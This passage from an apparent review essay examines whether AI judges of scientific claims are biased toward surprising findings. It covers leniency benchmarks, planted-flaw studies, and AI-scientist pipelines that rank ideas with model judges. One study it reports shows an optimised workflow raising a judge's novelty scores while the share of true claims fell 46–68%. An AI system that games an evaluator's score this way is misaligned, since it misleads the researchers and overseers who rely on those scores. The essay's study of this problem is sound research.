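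Luo and colleagues counted the version whose words a model predicted better as that model's choice. This works because real results are usually less surprising than altered ones. But a judge that always chose this way would be wrong whenever the true result was the more surprising of the two, so high average accuracy can hide a strong bias against surprising findings, which matter most here.

Language models can also predict results outside neuroscience. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt et al., 2024) found a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predictions and the measured effects in 70 US survey experiments. The correlation was about as high for unpublished experiments, so memorisation of published results doesn't explain it.

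Judging untested hypotheses seems harder. In the large survey by Bao and colleagues, LLM judges agreed with scientists most on how likely a hypothesis was to be true, but the correlation between their ratings was at most 0.35 on every criterion. The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended about two and a half times as much on its probability of being true as on its novelty. A model that copied their preferences perfectly would therefore also tend to hold back improbable ideas, at least before anyone had tested them.

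Bao and colleagues also found that models rarely propose that an expected effect is absent. Such a hypothesis is mildly contrarian, because it contradicts what people in the field expect. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models proposed them much less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, no model did. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this from a literature in which scientists seldom publish null results. Generating ideas and judging them are different tasks, but if models had a strong general tendency to contradict expectations, they should have proposed more of these hypotheses.

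Asking AI judges to predict which published findings will replicate would come closer to testing for contrarianism bias. But we can't tell from the expert bets in past replication projects which findings were surprising, because the experts had seen the original evidence before betting.

### Claims that someone can check

There is almost no direct evidence on how AI judges treat surprising and expected conclusions when the truth is known. The closest comes from an experiment in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, November 2026). It used two public tables of machine-learning results, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, which record how well every network or setting in a fixed collection performs. Models proposed claims of the form "changing this part helps more when that other part has this value", and Yang and Shi checked every claim exactly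 against the tables. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims for NAS-Bench-201 were true, and only 41 of the 296 for HPOBench.

Other language models had estimated the probability of every possible claim without seeing the results. Yang and Shi adjusted these estimates to match how often such claims were actually true, and scored each set of claims as

$$R=\sum_h (T_h-\pi_h),$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if it is false, and $\pi_h$ is its adjusted probability. A true claim with a probability of 0.2 adds 0.8 to the score, and a false one with the same probability subtracts 0.2. A positive total means that the claims were true more often than the other models expected.

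In one part of the study, an automatic optimiser rewrote a generator's instructions and workflow to raise the novelty and quality scores that Claude Opus gave the generator's claims. The scores rose on both tables and for all three generators, but the share of true claims fell by 46–68%.

So once a system had learned to pursue a high score from this judge, that score was a poor guide to truth. It is less certain that the judge preferred surprising claims. It was instructed to reward novelty, and the optimised claims could also have differed in how they sounded. Part of the fall might come from a move towards types of claim that are less often true, although on HPOBench it also appeared within each type. The result comes from one optimised workflow, produced by one run of the optimiser. "Surprising" here means surprising to other language models, because no experts rated the claims.

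Seeking out claims that others doubt does not have to reduce accuracy. In another part of the study, Yang and Shi had the generator draft 30 claims and keep 10, preferring those it believed but expected other models to doubt. For Claude Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, this raised $R$ by 1.77 per run and the share of true claims from 79% to 83%. About 0.73 of the gain came from including fewer false claims that lowered $R$. The gain was not statistically significant when they used Sonnet's own estimates to measure surprise.

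How Sonnet selected claims is also unclear. When it rated claims separately, it gave a probability of at least 55% to 27% of those it had kept and 45% of those it had dropped. So it does not seem to have followed the instruction literally, though it still chose well.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would use four groups of claims: expected and true, expected and false, surprising and true, and surprising and false. Experimenters would show the judge each claim with the evidence from its original study, and would know from larger follow-up studies which claims held up. All the results would have to date from after the judge's training, and the judge could not have access to search.

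One editor would write every abstract to the same template, so that no group sounded bolder than another. The studies would also need to be equally new. Otherwise, a judge with novelty bias could score surprising claims higher just because more of them came from unexplored areas.

Experts would see the question and the design, but not the results, and then rate how probable each claim was. They should give a probability to every possible outcome, including no effect, because asking about only one can mislead. Yang and Shi at first asked models only for the probability that an effect would be higher under some condition. The resulting measure of surprise depended on the direction of the claim and produced an apparent improvement that disappeared when they asked about all three outcomes (higher, lower and no effect).

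The experimenters then need to separate the judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones and its general readiness to approve. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, which concerns judges of text and images, uses a standard method for this. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) defines

$$d'=z(C)-z(I), \qquad c=\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(C)+z(I)],$$

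where $C$ is the share of false claims that the judge rejects and $I$ is the share of true claims that it rejects. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A higher $d'$ means that the judge is better at telling true from false. A higher $c$ means that it rejects more readily.

Calculating both figures separately for expected and surprising claims would distinguish several kinds of judge. These approval rates are invented:

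| Judge | Expected, true | Expected, false | Surprising, true | Surprising, false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-handed | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Contrarian | 80% | 20% | 93% | 41% |
| Holds surprising claims back | 80% | 20% | 59% | 7% |
| Lenient towards everything | 93% | 41% | 93% | 41% |
| Goes by expectations alone | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

The first three judges are equally good at telling true from false, with a $d'$ of about 1.7 for both expected and surprising claims. They differ in how readily they approve surprising claims, where $c$ is 0 for the even-handed judge, −0.62 for the contrarian judge, which approves them more readily, and +0.62 for the judge that approves them less readily. The lenient judge has a $c$ of −0.62 for both kinds of claim, so it differs from the contrarian judge only on expected claims. The last judge's verdicts don't depend on the evidence,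 and its $d'$ is 0.

The contrarian pattern, in which a judge needs less evidence for surprising claims than for expected ones, would be stronger evidence of bias than the opposite pattern. Outside the experiment, surprising claims are less often true than expected ones, so a sensible judge should require stronger evidence for them, not weaker. In the experiment, half of the surprising claims are true by design, so a judge that hasn't been told this may reject too many of them for a good reason. Telling the judge the proportions would help.

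Experimenters could also compare soundness scores for surprising and unsurprising claims. Higher scores for surprising claims would suggest contrarianism bias, and lower scores the opposite bias. To hold study quality constant, the experimenters could reverse the result in each abstract, as in the invented chemistry example, and leave the rest unchanged. Because the reversed abstracts would be fictional, they could test the soundness scores but not the judge's ability to identify true findings.

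Two more versions of each abstract would separate contrarianism from the other biases. One would add "for the first time" to measure the reaction to claimed novelty. The other would come with a comment from the user supporting or doubting the conclusion, to measure sycophancy.

The hard part is finding enough surprising claims that are true. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the hypothetical contrarian judge's jump from 20% to 41% approval of false claims, researchers need about 75 claims in each group. If experts are right to give surprising claims an average 10% chance of being true, researchers would have to test about 750 of them to find 75 true ones. Tables like Yang and Shi's make each test as easy as looking up a number, but they cover narrow technical questions on which few experts have strong expectations that a result could contradict.

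## Whether AI judges check that a claim is sound

A lenient judge can seem to favour surprising claims even when someone checks everything it approved. Surprising claims are false more often than ordinary ones, so a larger share of the surprising claims it approves will be wrong. The checker needs to know the judge's false-positive rate, the share of unsound work it approves, before concluding that it is biased towards surprising claims.

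### Judging proposals without their results

In *SoundnessBench* (May 2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues measured this rate for machine-learning research. They started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and agreed closely about soundness. They classed papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more out of 4 as high-soundness and those with 2 or less as low-soundness, and dropped the rest.

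Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned each paper back into a proposal, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments close to the authors' wording and leaving out the results. Other models split each proposal into single claims and checked whether the original paper supported them. Ho and colleagues discarded proposals in which less than 70% of the claims were supported. That left 641 high-soundness and 458 low-soundness proposals, 1,099 in all.

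Twelve models read each proposal's hypothesis and experiments, wrote a justification and classified its soundness as high or low. On average they approved 91.8% of the high-soundness proposals and 74.0% of the low-soundness ones. The table shows six of the models. Its last column is $d'$, the previous section's measure of how well a judge tells good from bad, calculated here from the two approval rates.

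| Model | Approved, low-soundness | Approved, high-soundness | $d'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 1.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 1.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% | 96.1% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 0.46 |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest false-positive rate of the twelve, and it still approved more than a third of the low-soundness proposals. It also turned down a quarter of the good ones. By $d'$, the two Claude models separated good from bad slightly better than GPT-5.4 did, so GPT-5.4's advantage was mostly strictness. (A stricter prompt cut false approvals at the cost of many more false rejections, which the section on remedies takes up.)

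Ho and colleagues also tested rules that ignore a proposal's content. One rule, which used only length, correctly classified 58.5% of the low-soundness proposals and 63.3% of the high-soundness ones, for an average of 60.9%. The average model scored about 59%, roughly the same as the length rule, though the rule had a slight advantage because Ho and colleagues used the labels to set its cutoff.

### How good are the labels?

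The conference reviewers had read complete papers, so some of their low soundness scores may have been due to problems in the results, which the models never saw. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. Of these 327, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers called unsound and 65.3% of those with low scores from the conference reviewers.

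The published scores imply that the experts and the conference reviewers gave the same label to only 260 of the 327 proposals, and that the experts rejected 50 of the 119 that the reviewers had scored highly. But this disagreement can't explain most of the false approvals, because the models approved 63.3% of the 191 proposals that both groups considered unsound.

A more awkward problem is that the prompt combined the quality of the hypothesis and the quality of the experiments in one rating. It described a "high" proposal as a strong scientific contribution with a clear and meaningful hypothesis and rigorous experiments, and a "low" one as having a vague or trivial hypothesis, weak experiments or fundamental flaws. Under this wording, a model could reasonably let an interesting hypothesis make up for a weak experiment. Some of the false approvals may therefore reflect credit for the idea,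 which a test of soundness should exclude.

Ho and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Memory.** On proposals from ICLR 2026 alone, which the models were less likely to have seen in training, the false-positive rate was 77.5%, compared with 73.9% on the full set. Masking the names of methods changed the results by about one percentage point.
- **Missing literature.** An agent that searched earlier papers approved almost everything at its ordinary thresholds. At a much stricter one it still approved 65.7% of low-soundness proposals, along with 73.3% of high-soundness ones.
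- **Training to please users.** A version of Qwen3.5-35B without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, rejected 19.0% of low-soundness proposals. The tuned version rejected 19.2%. In this family, at least, the leniency doesn't come from learning to be agreeable.

The models do take a proposal's methods into account. Ho and colleagues took 100 high-soundness proposals and replaced their datasets and metrics with ones from an unrelated field, so that the experiments could no longer test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It caught these glaring mismatches but let through many of the subtler flaws that real researchers leave in their plans.

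### What an approval is worth

Suppose that a judge approves true claims as often as the average model approved high-soundness proposals, and false claims as often as it approved low-soundness ones. This is only an illustration, because soundness is not truth. A careful study can mislead, and a sloppy one can reach the right answer. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an approved claim is true:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{0.918}{0.740}.$$

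The last fraction is about 1.24, so an approval barely changes the odds that a claim is true. Here is what happens to 1,000 ordinary claims, half of them true, and 1,000 surprising claims, a tenth of them true.

| | Ordinary claims | Surprising claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True before review | 500 | 100 |
| True and approved | 459 | 92 |
| False and approved | 370 | 666 |
| Share of approved claims that are true | 55% | 12% |

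This judge does not favor surprising claims. It treats false claims the same way whether they are surprising or ordinary, and it approves 76% of surprising claims overall, compared with 83% of ordinary ones. Yet 88% of the surprising claims it approves are false, so the number of false surprising claims a judge approves is not evidence of contrarianism bias.

At GPT-5.4's approval rates, an ordinary claim that it approves has a 68% chance of being true, and a surprising one has a 19% chance. For approval to raise a claim's chance of being true from 10% to 50%, a judge must be nine times as likely to approve a true claim as a false one. A judge that approves 91.8% of true claims could therefore approve only about 10% of false ones, and none of the twelve models came close to a rate that low.

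A judge could also weigh the prior by requiring stronger evidence for claims that were improbable to begin with. That would remove many of the 666 false approvals, but it works well only if the judge can tell strong evidence from weak. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI referee that can't. The referee accepts papers that agree with its own answer, and accepts dissenting papers with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on whether they are correct. When the referee's answer is wrong, it therefore filters out the correct papers. If the fixed probability is low enough, the accepted literature just reflects the referee's opinion, even when people wrote every paper. A judge that relied on the prior without checking the evidence would approve fewer false surprising claims, but it would also block true ones.

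### Harsh reviews that miss planted flaws

The judges in SoundnessBench look too lenient, but AI reviewers can also look far too harsh. In October 2026, Hamroun had four current models review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* (*Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, 2026). Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate ranged from 17.5% to 100% by model.

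Hamroun also gave the models versions of the same articles, each with one planted methodological or statistical error suited to the field. The weakest model caught 17.0% of the errors and the strongest 60.5%.

So a model can be harsh without being accurate. If it asks for major revision of every article, its verdicts don't distinguish doctored articles from clean ones. The 75.6% is not a rate of wrongful rejection, though, because papers published in *Nature* can have flaws, and human reviewers at such journals often ask for major revisions too. The missed flaws are stronger evidence of inaccuracy, since Hamroun knew they were there.

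Human reviewers also miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes controlled trials in which they found between a quarter and a third of the errors that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. The strongest of the four models probably did better than a typical human reviewer, though the comparison is loose because the papers and flaws differ from Hamroun's.

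Results also depend heavily on the system. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The two best systems caught 84.4% of the general errors in the machine-learning papers. Two open-weight reviewers tuned for machine learning caught less than 3% of the errors in the machine-learning papers.

Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, but Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also add up when the results are pooled. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A reviewer can spot a wrong number by reading closely, but has to think of what should be in the paper to notice that a control is missing.

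Some flaws are almost impossible to detect from the text alone. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an audit of automated research systems for hidden methodological failures, using an evenly balanced set of cases. Auditors who had only the manuscript were right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they had records of how the system had done the work, they were right 81.5% of the time.

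A model does much better when it can run its own tests. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a model could query medical prediction programs and study their answers. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs across 24 flawed programs. An ordinary audit script found the flaws in all 24, so the task suited systematic testing. Models' poor detection of flaws in manuscripts may be due as much to having only the text to read as to their own weaknesses.

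### Why some judges are lenient and others harsh

A model's strictness can change between versions released months apart. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had two versions of Claude Opus review the same 183 randomly drawn submissions to ICLR 2027. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, gave 62% of them a rating on the accept side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 10%, and no paper moved up. Across the whole conference, about 24% of human reviewers' initial ratings were on the accept side.

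The two versions still ranked papers similarly. On another 57 submissions, their percentile estimates correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. SoundnessBench's 74.0% therefore applies to the particular models and prompt it tested. Opus 4.6 was one of the lenient judges in that benchmark, and its successors might reject most of the low-soundness proposals, perhaps along with most of the sound ones.

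Guo traced part of the fall in ratings to the criticism itself. After the reviews were rewritten into a neutral template, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked the weaknesses against the text of 30 papers and found support for 83% of the newer version's points and 87% of the older one's, so the harsher version wasn't making things up much more often.

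But a paper with many real faults isn't necessarily bad, because a determined reader can find faults in nearly any paper. Guo also collected reviews of papers that had won awards at major conferences. Among the papers the models didn't recognise, GPT-6.1 Sol rated 16 of 20 below the acceptance line and GPT-6 Astra rated 18 of 20 below it. Both models placed the award winners at about the same percentile as ordinary submissions.

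### Reviews that beat the experts'

The best case for AI reviewers comes from King and Worthington, who found in October 2026 that AI reviews were better than strong human ones on every measure they built. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts twice, once with the experts' guidelines and no tools, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search.

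GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without being told who had written them. To test whether writing style alone explained its choices, King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Former editors of major journals judged a sample of the reviews and also preferred the AI's.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. In finance, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) concludes that an AI referee can tell whether a paper is right and clearly written, but not whether it matters. This differs from SoundnessBench, where the weakness was in judging soundness, although the finance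 referee read papers rather than bare proposals.

These results are compatible with the planted-flaw studies, which measured how many flaws reviewers missed. King and Worthington measured how many of a reviewer's claims were wrong. They couldn't count missed flaws because they used real drafts, which don't come with a list of their flaws. Suppose a review makes ten points, nine of them correct, but overlooks the fact that the treated patients were healthier from the start. The correct points would help the author, but an editor who trusted the review could publish a false result.

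The guidelines also called for comprehensive, helpful reviews that did not focus on whether a paper met a particular standard. Opus 4.8 may be excellent at writing such reviews and still be poor at deciding which papers to approve. An author can ignore a bad comment with little harm done, but an automated system that acts on a mistaken approval has no other check to catch the error.

### Finding a flaw and weighing it

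One low-soundness proposal in SoundnessBench was for a speech-processing method that trains on sound and video but runs on only one of them. Its hypothesis was partly that the method would be more efficient, but its metrics did not include efficiency. GPT-5.4 called this omission important but approved the proposal anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might already cover such measurements implicitly. Drawing on a few examples, Ho and colleagues hypothesize that both models noticed the gap but gave more weight to the familiar datasets and sensible baselines.

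Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, found the same habit on a larger scale. They built 1,858 pairs, each containing an experiment proposal reconstructed from a published paper and a copy with one added flaw. The typical edit changed only 2% of the text. Claude Opus 5 picked the original, whichever came first, in 77.9% of the pairs. Scoring the proposals one at a time is closer to real use and proved harder. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 gave the original the higher score 68.8% of the time, where chance is 50%.

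Those figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models found easy, and their human checkers' verdicts imply that about 14% of the pairs had no clear flaw.

When the models chose the flawed version, they had often identified its flaw in their reasoning. In one case, the tampered design leaked some of the right answers to the system under test. The model noticed the leak but called it minor, and preferred that design because it disclosed the leak. In other cases, models treated extra detail as rigour or took common practice as proof of validity.

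A preference for common practice is nearly the opposite of a taste for the unconventional, but it applies to methods rather than conclusions. A paper with standard datasets and a familiar design would benefit from it just as much if its conclusion were startling.

### Do judges miss more errors in surprising papers?

These studies show that AI judges often approve unsound work, but none tested whether they do so more often when a claim is surprising. SoundnessBench sorted proposals by soundness but not by how probable their hypotheses were. Hamroun, Litvak and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* report detection by model or by type of error, but not by how surprising the paper's conclusion was. King and Worthington compared reviewers but didn't compare kinds of claim.

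A surprising result might make an AI judge look harder for a mistake, as a good human referee would. Or the judge might be more lenient because the conclusion is exciting, which would be a halo effect.

Researchers could get a first answer from SoundnessBench's data with little extra work. Experts would read each low-soundness hypothesis without the experimental plan and estimate the chance that it is true. If the 458 proposals split evenly into surprising and ordinary ones, comparing a typical model's false-positive rates between the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points. But surprising hypotheses may have different kinds of flaws, so a gap might reflect the flaws rather than the surprise. Researchers could address this by planting the same flaw in matched papers, half with expected conclusions and half with surprising ones.

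## AI-scientist systems: what happens when a judge's scores choose the research

An *AI-scientist system* is a pipeline in which models propose ideas, run experiments, write papers and often judge the results. The judge's score often determines what happens next, so the same bias can affect one piece of research at several points.

### Where The AI Scientist uses a judge

One of the best-known systems is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. One extends a program written by people, and the other writes its code from scratch.

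In the version that extends existing code, a model plays an ambitious PhD student and proposes variations on ideas in a growing archive. It rates each of its ideas from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, but does not rate whether the hypothesis is likely to be true. The system then searches the literature and discards ideas too similar to published work. This avoids duplication, but it also means the system will hardly ever choose to replicate a finding. A soundness check at this stage would prevent the most wasted work, though the models that Ho and colleagues tested for this purpose approved most of the low-soundness proposals.

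The version that writes its own code runs experiments in a branching tree, where each attempt builds on an earlier one. A vision model rejects attempts whose plots have problems such as missing legends. GPT-4o chooses which working attempts to develop, based on factors such as performance, how training progressed and plot quality. The search has four stages, and after each one a model keeps only the most promising attempt.

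These judges are given real results, so a bold claim alone shouldn't raise their scores much. But picking the best-looking of many results favours lucky ones. The system partly guards against this by repeating experiments with different random seeds.

After the system writes a paper, its Automated Reviewer uses o4-mini to write five reviews based on the NeurIPS guidelines, and a model acting as area chair combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with real ones from ICLR and used the two NeurIPS 2021 committees as a human baseline. The last column is $d'$, a measure of how well a judge separates two groups, calculated here from the published error rates.

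| Judge | Accepted, of papers the conference or other committee accepted | Accepted, of papers it rejected | $d'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 1.08 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 83% | 52% | 0.90 |
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 0.90 |

On the 2025 papers, which o4-mini could not have seen in training, the reviewer separated good papers from bad about as well as a human committee did, but it accepted papers far more readily. The comparison is rough because the conferences had different papers, and the 52% is not a false-positive rate. The developers seem to have expected leniency early on. In the original system, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), they prompted the reviewer to reject a paper if it was unsure.

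The Automated Reviewer scores a paper after its experiments are finished, so the score can't affect which experiments that paper includes. But Yamada and colleagues also used the scores to compare models and settings, and found that newer models and more computing power produced higher-scoring papers. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring settings is also selecting for any biases in the reviewer's scores.

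The system's test with human reviewers is weak evidence of what its own judges would have chosen. Yamada and colleagues submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results that accepted 70% of submissions. One averaged 6.33, above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team had filtered the outputs by hand at each stage for relevance to the workshop, working code and correct formatting. The successful paper reported a negative result, as suited the workshop, so its score probably didn't come from a grand claim.

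### Co-Scientist's tournament

The AI Scientist develops new ideas from old ones in its archive. Google's Co-Scientist, a system for generating hypotheses, adds a tournament to decide which ideas to develop further. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which consists of several agents that are copies of the Gemini model with different instructions.

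A scientist states a goal, one agent writes hypotheses and another reviews them. A ranking agent then runs matches between pairs of hypotheses. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. A win raises the rating, and a win over a higher-rated hypothesis raises it more. The agent compares the leading hypotheses through simulated debates about their novelty, correctness and testability, and gives lower-ranked ones a single quick comparison.

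The results return to the generator in two ways. An evolution agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses into new ones, which must also compete. Another agent summarises recurring points from the reviews and debates, and the system adds this summary to every agent's prompt. If surprising hypotheses kept winning, the generator would get both surprising hypotheses to build on and advice to produce more of them. The summary can also carry useful warnings, for example that candidate drugs for a brain disease often fail to reach the brain.

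Elo ratings, averaged over 203 research goals, rose during the runs. Gottweis and colleagues point out that these ratings are not based on an independent ground truth, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses did better with the same judge. Some of the improvement is probably real, since refinement by the evolution agent raised precision from 70.9% to 75.4% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers.

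The novelty judgments depended heavily on web search. The reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Co-Scientist's quick first review doesn't use search, but hypotheses that pass it get a full review that does.

Experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other AI systems on 11 goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, though ranking the four systems at random would give each an average of 2.5. The experts also gave it the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09), but they did not rate correctness.

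Laboratory tests are better evidence. Experts chose five drugs for a type of leukaemia from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. The system was then told to suggest drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence in this disease. Experts chose three of these, and one, KIRA6, worked. It affected one leukaemia cell line at an eighteenth of the concentration needed to affect non-cancerous control cells, but two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control.

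So a tournament that rewards novelty can produce hypotheses that hold up. How much the ranking contributed is unclear, because experts picked from the top of the list and no low-ranked drugs were tested for comparison. A newer system, *CytoCoScientist* (2026), also lacks this comparison. Its model compares biological hypotheses in pairs, with novelty among its criteria, and only the top four in each round are tested against patient data. The system logs each prediction before the test and separately reports effects opposite to those predicted, which is good practice. But if the judge wrongly ranks a good hypothesis fifth in a round, that round's tests won't reveal the mistake.

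### AutoDiscovery: surprise as the reward

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explores a dataset without a research question, with surprise as its explicit goal. A model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs an analysis, and reads the result. The system then measures how far the result changed the model's belief.

Let $\theta$ be the probability that the data support the hypothesis. The system asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true before the analysis, and $n$ times after it (30 each with GPT-4o). If the model answers "true" $k$ times before and $k'$ times after, its beliefs are

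$$P(\theta)=\text{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k), \qquad P(\theta\mid\text{result})=\text{Beta}(1+k+k',\;1+2n-k-k').$$

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$BS = D_{KL}\big(P(\theta\mid\text{result})\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)=\int P(\theta\mid\text{result})\,\log\frac{P(\theta\mid\text{result})}{P(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

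A result counts as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 50%. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before the analysis and 3 times after. The average belief falls from 78% to 45%, so the result counts as a surprise. If the model instead answered "true" 12 times after the analysis, the average would fall only to 60%, and the result wouldn't count.

In the original version, every surprise earned a reward of 1, whatever its size. The search spent more of its budget on lines of enquiry that had produced surprises, but also some on lines it had barely explored. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the divergence with the change in average belief and made the reward grow with the size of that change.

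Agarwal and colleagues chose surprise because the usual alternatives seemed worse. Other systems ask a model whether an idea is interesting, but human scientists disagree so much about this that a model's judgment is unlikely to be reliable. Searching for diverse hypotheses gives little guidance when there are so many to choose from. They also cite Shi and Evans, who found that improbable combinations of ideas tend to have more scientific impact.

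This reward differs from a preference for contrarian claims because the system gives it only after a test. A wild hypothesis gets no reward if the model doubts it and the data contradict it. Most of the surprises were ordinary hypotheses that unexpectedly failed, which receive the full reward. Human reviewers may similarly value papers that change their beliefs, which is the explanation Teplitskiy and colleagues favour.

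#### Were the surprises surprising, and were they right?

AutoDiscovery searches for hypotheses that change a model's beliefs. Across 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more of these surprises than other search methods with the same budget of 500 hypotheses. Measuring belief change also identified surprising hypotheses much better than asking the model for a verdict. In a study of more than 500 hypotheses from four datasets, people were surprised by 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises, compared with 15% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the model called interesting and 11% when it rewarded those that the model called surprising.

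The paper calls the annotators domain experts, but the researchers recruited them online and required only a master's or doctorate in a technical field. Among the annotators most familiar with the dataset, the share was 62%. People rated the findings from all four kinds of search about equally interesting (0.73–0.76 on a 0-to-1 scale), so rewarding surprise did not make the findings more interesting to them.

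Nobody rated whether the findings were true. In the closest check, members of the research team reviewed 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98.6% valid and 98.0% faithfully implemented. Careless coding is therefore unlikely to explain most of the surprises.

But a valid analysis can still give a wrong answer, and a search for failed expectations will tend to find weak tests. Suppose an expected effect is real, but the dataset is so small that 60% of analyses would miss it. If the model treats "not significant" as "false", each miss counts as a surprise. This could well happen in practice, since one of the published example analyses looks for an interaction between education and brain pathology in only 80 donors.

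In an experiment in the February update, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 statements for this claim and 25 against, its probability fell to 0.51, as if it had no earlier estimate. Combining the earlier estimate with the new evidence mathematically gave 0.74, which is why AutoDiscovery does this calculation itself. Any AI judge that ignored its earlier estimate in this way would overestimate how likely surprising papers are to be right, but the experiment tested only one claim on an old model.

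### How selection amplifies a bias

A small bias in a score can have a large effect when a system keeps only the highest-scoring idea. Let $q$ be an idea's quality and $s$ its surprise, both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with correlation $\rho$. The judge gives the score

$$x = q + b\,s + e,$$

where $b$ is the weight it gives to surprise and $e$ is independent normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Then

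$$\text{Var}(x)=1+b^2+2b\rho+\sigma^2, \qquad \text{Cov}(q,x)=1+b\rho.$$

For normal variables, ideas with score $x$ have an average quality of $x\,\text{Cov}(q,x)/\text{Var}(x)$. The best of $n$ independent ideas has an expected score of $m(n)\sqrt{\text{Var}(x)}$, where $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. Putting these together gives

$$E[q_{\text{winner}}]=m(n)\,\frac{1+b\rho}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2b\rho+\sigma^2}}.$$

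The winner's expected surprise has the same form, with $b+\rho$ in the numerator. The table uses $n=100$ (so $m$ is about 2.51), $\rho=-0.5$ and $\sigma=1$.

| Weight on surprise, $b$ | Winner's quality | Winner's surprise | Winner's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.77 | −0.89 | 3.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.00 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 0.89 | +0.89 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 0.00 | +1.88 | 5.02 |
| 3 | −0.44 | +2.22 | 7.09 |

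Moving $b$ from 0 to 1 halves the winner's quality and changes the winner from unusually unsurprising to unusually surprising. The value $b=1$ is an assumption for illustration, and neither of the two studies discussed here measured $b$. ChatGPT's choices in Machado's funding study had no clear link to novelty, while the optimised claims in Yang and Shi's experiment were what we would expect if their judge gave novelty a large weight.

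The winner's score is 3.55 in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the scores would see no difference. With larger values of $b$, the scores rise while quality falls. This is a reason not to treat rising Elo ratings or Automated Reviewer scores as proof of better research.

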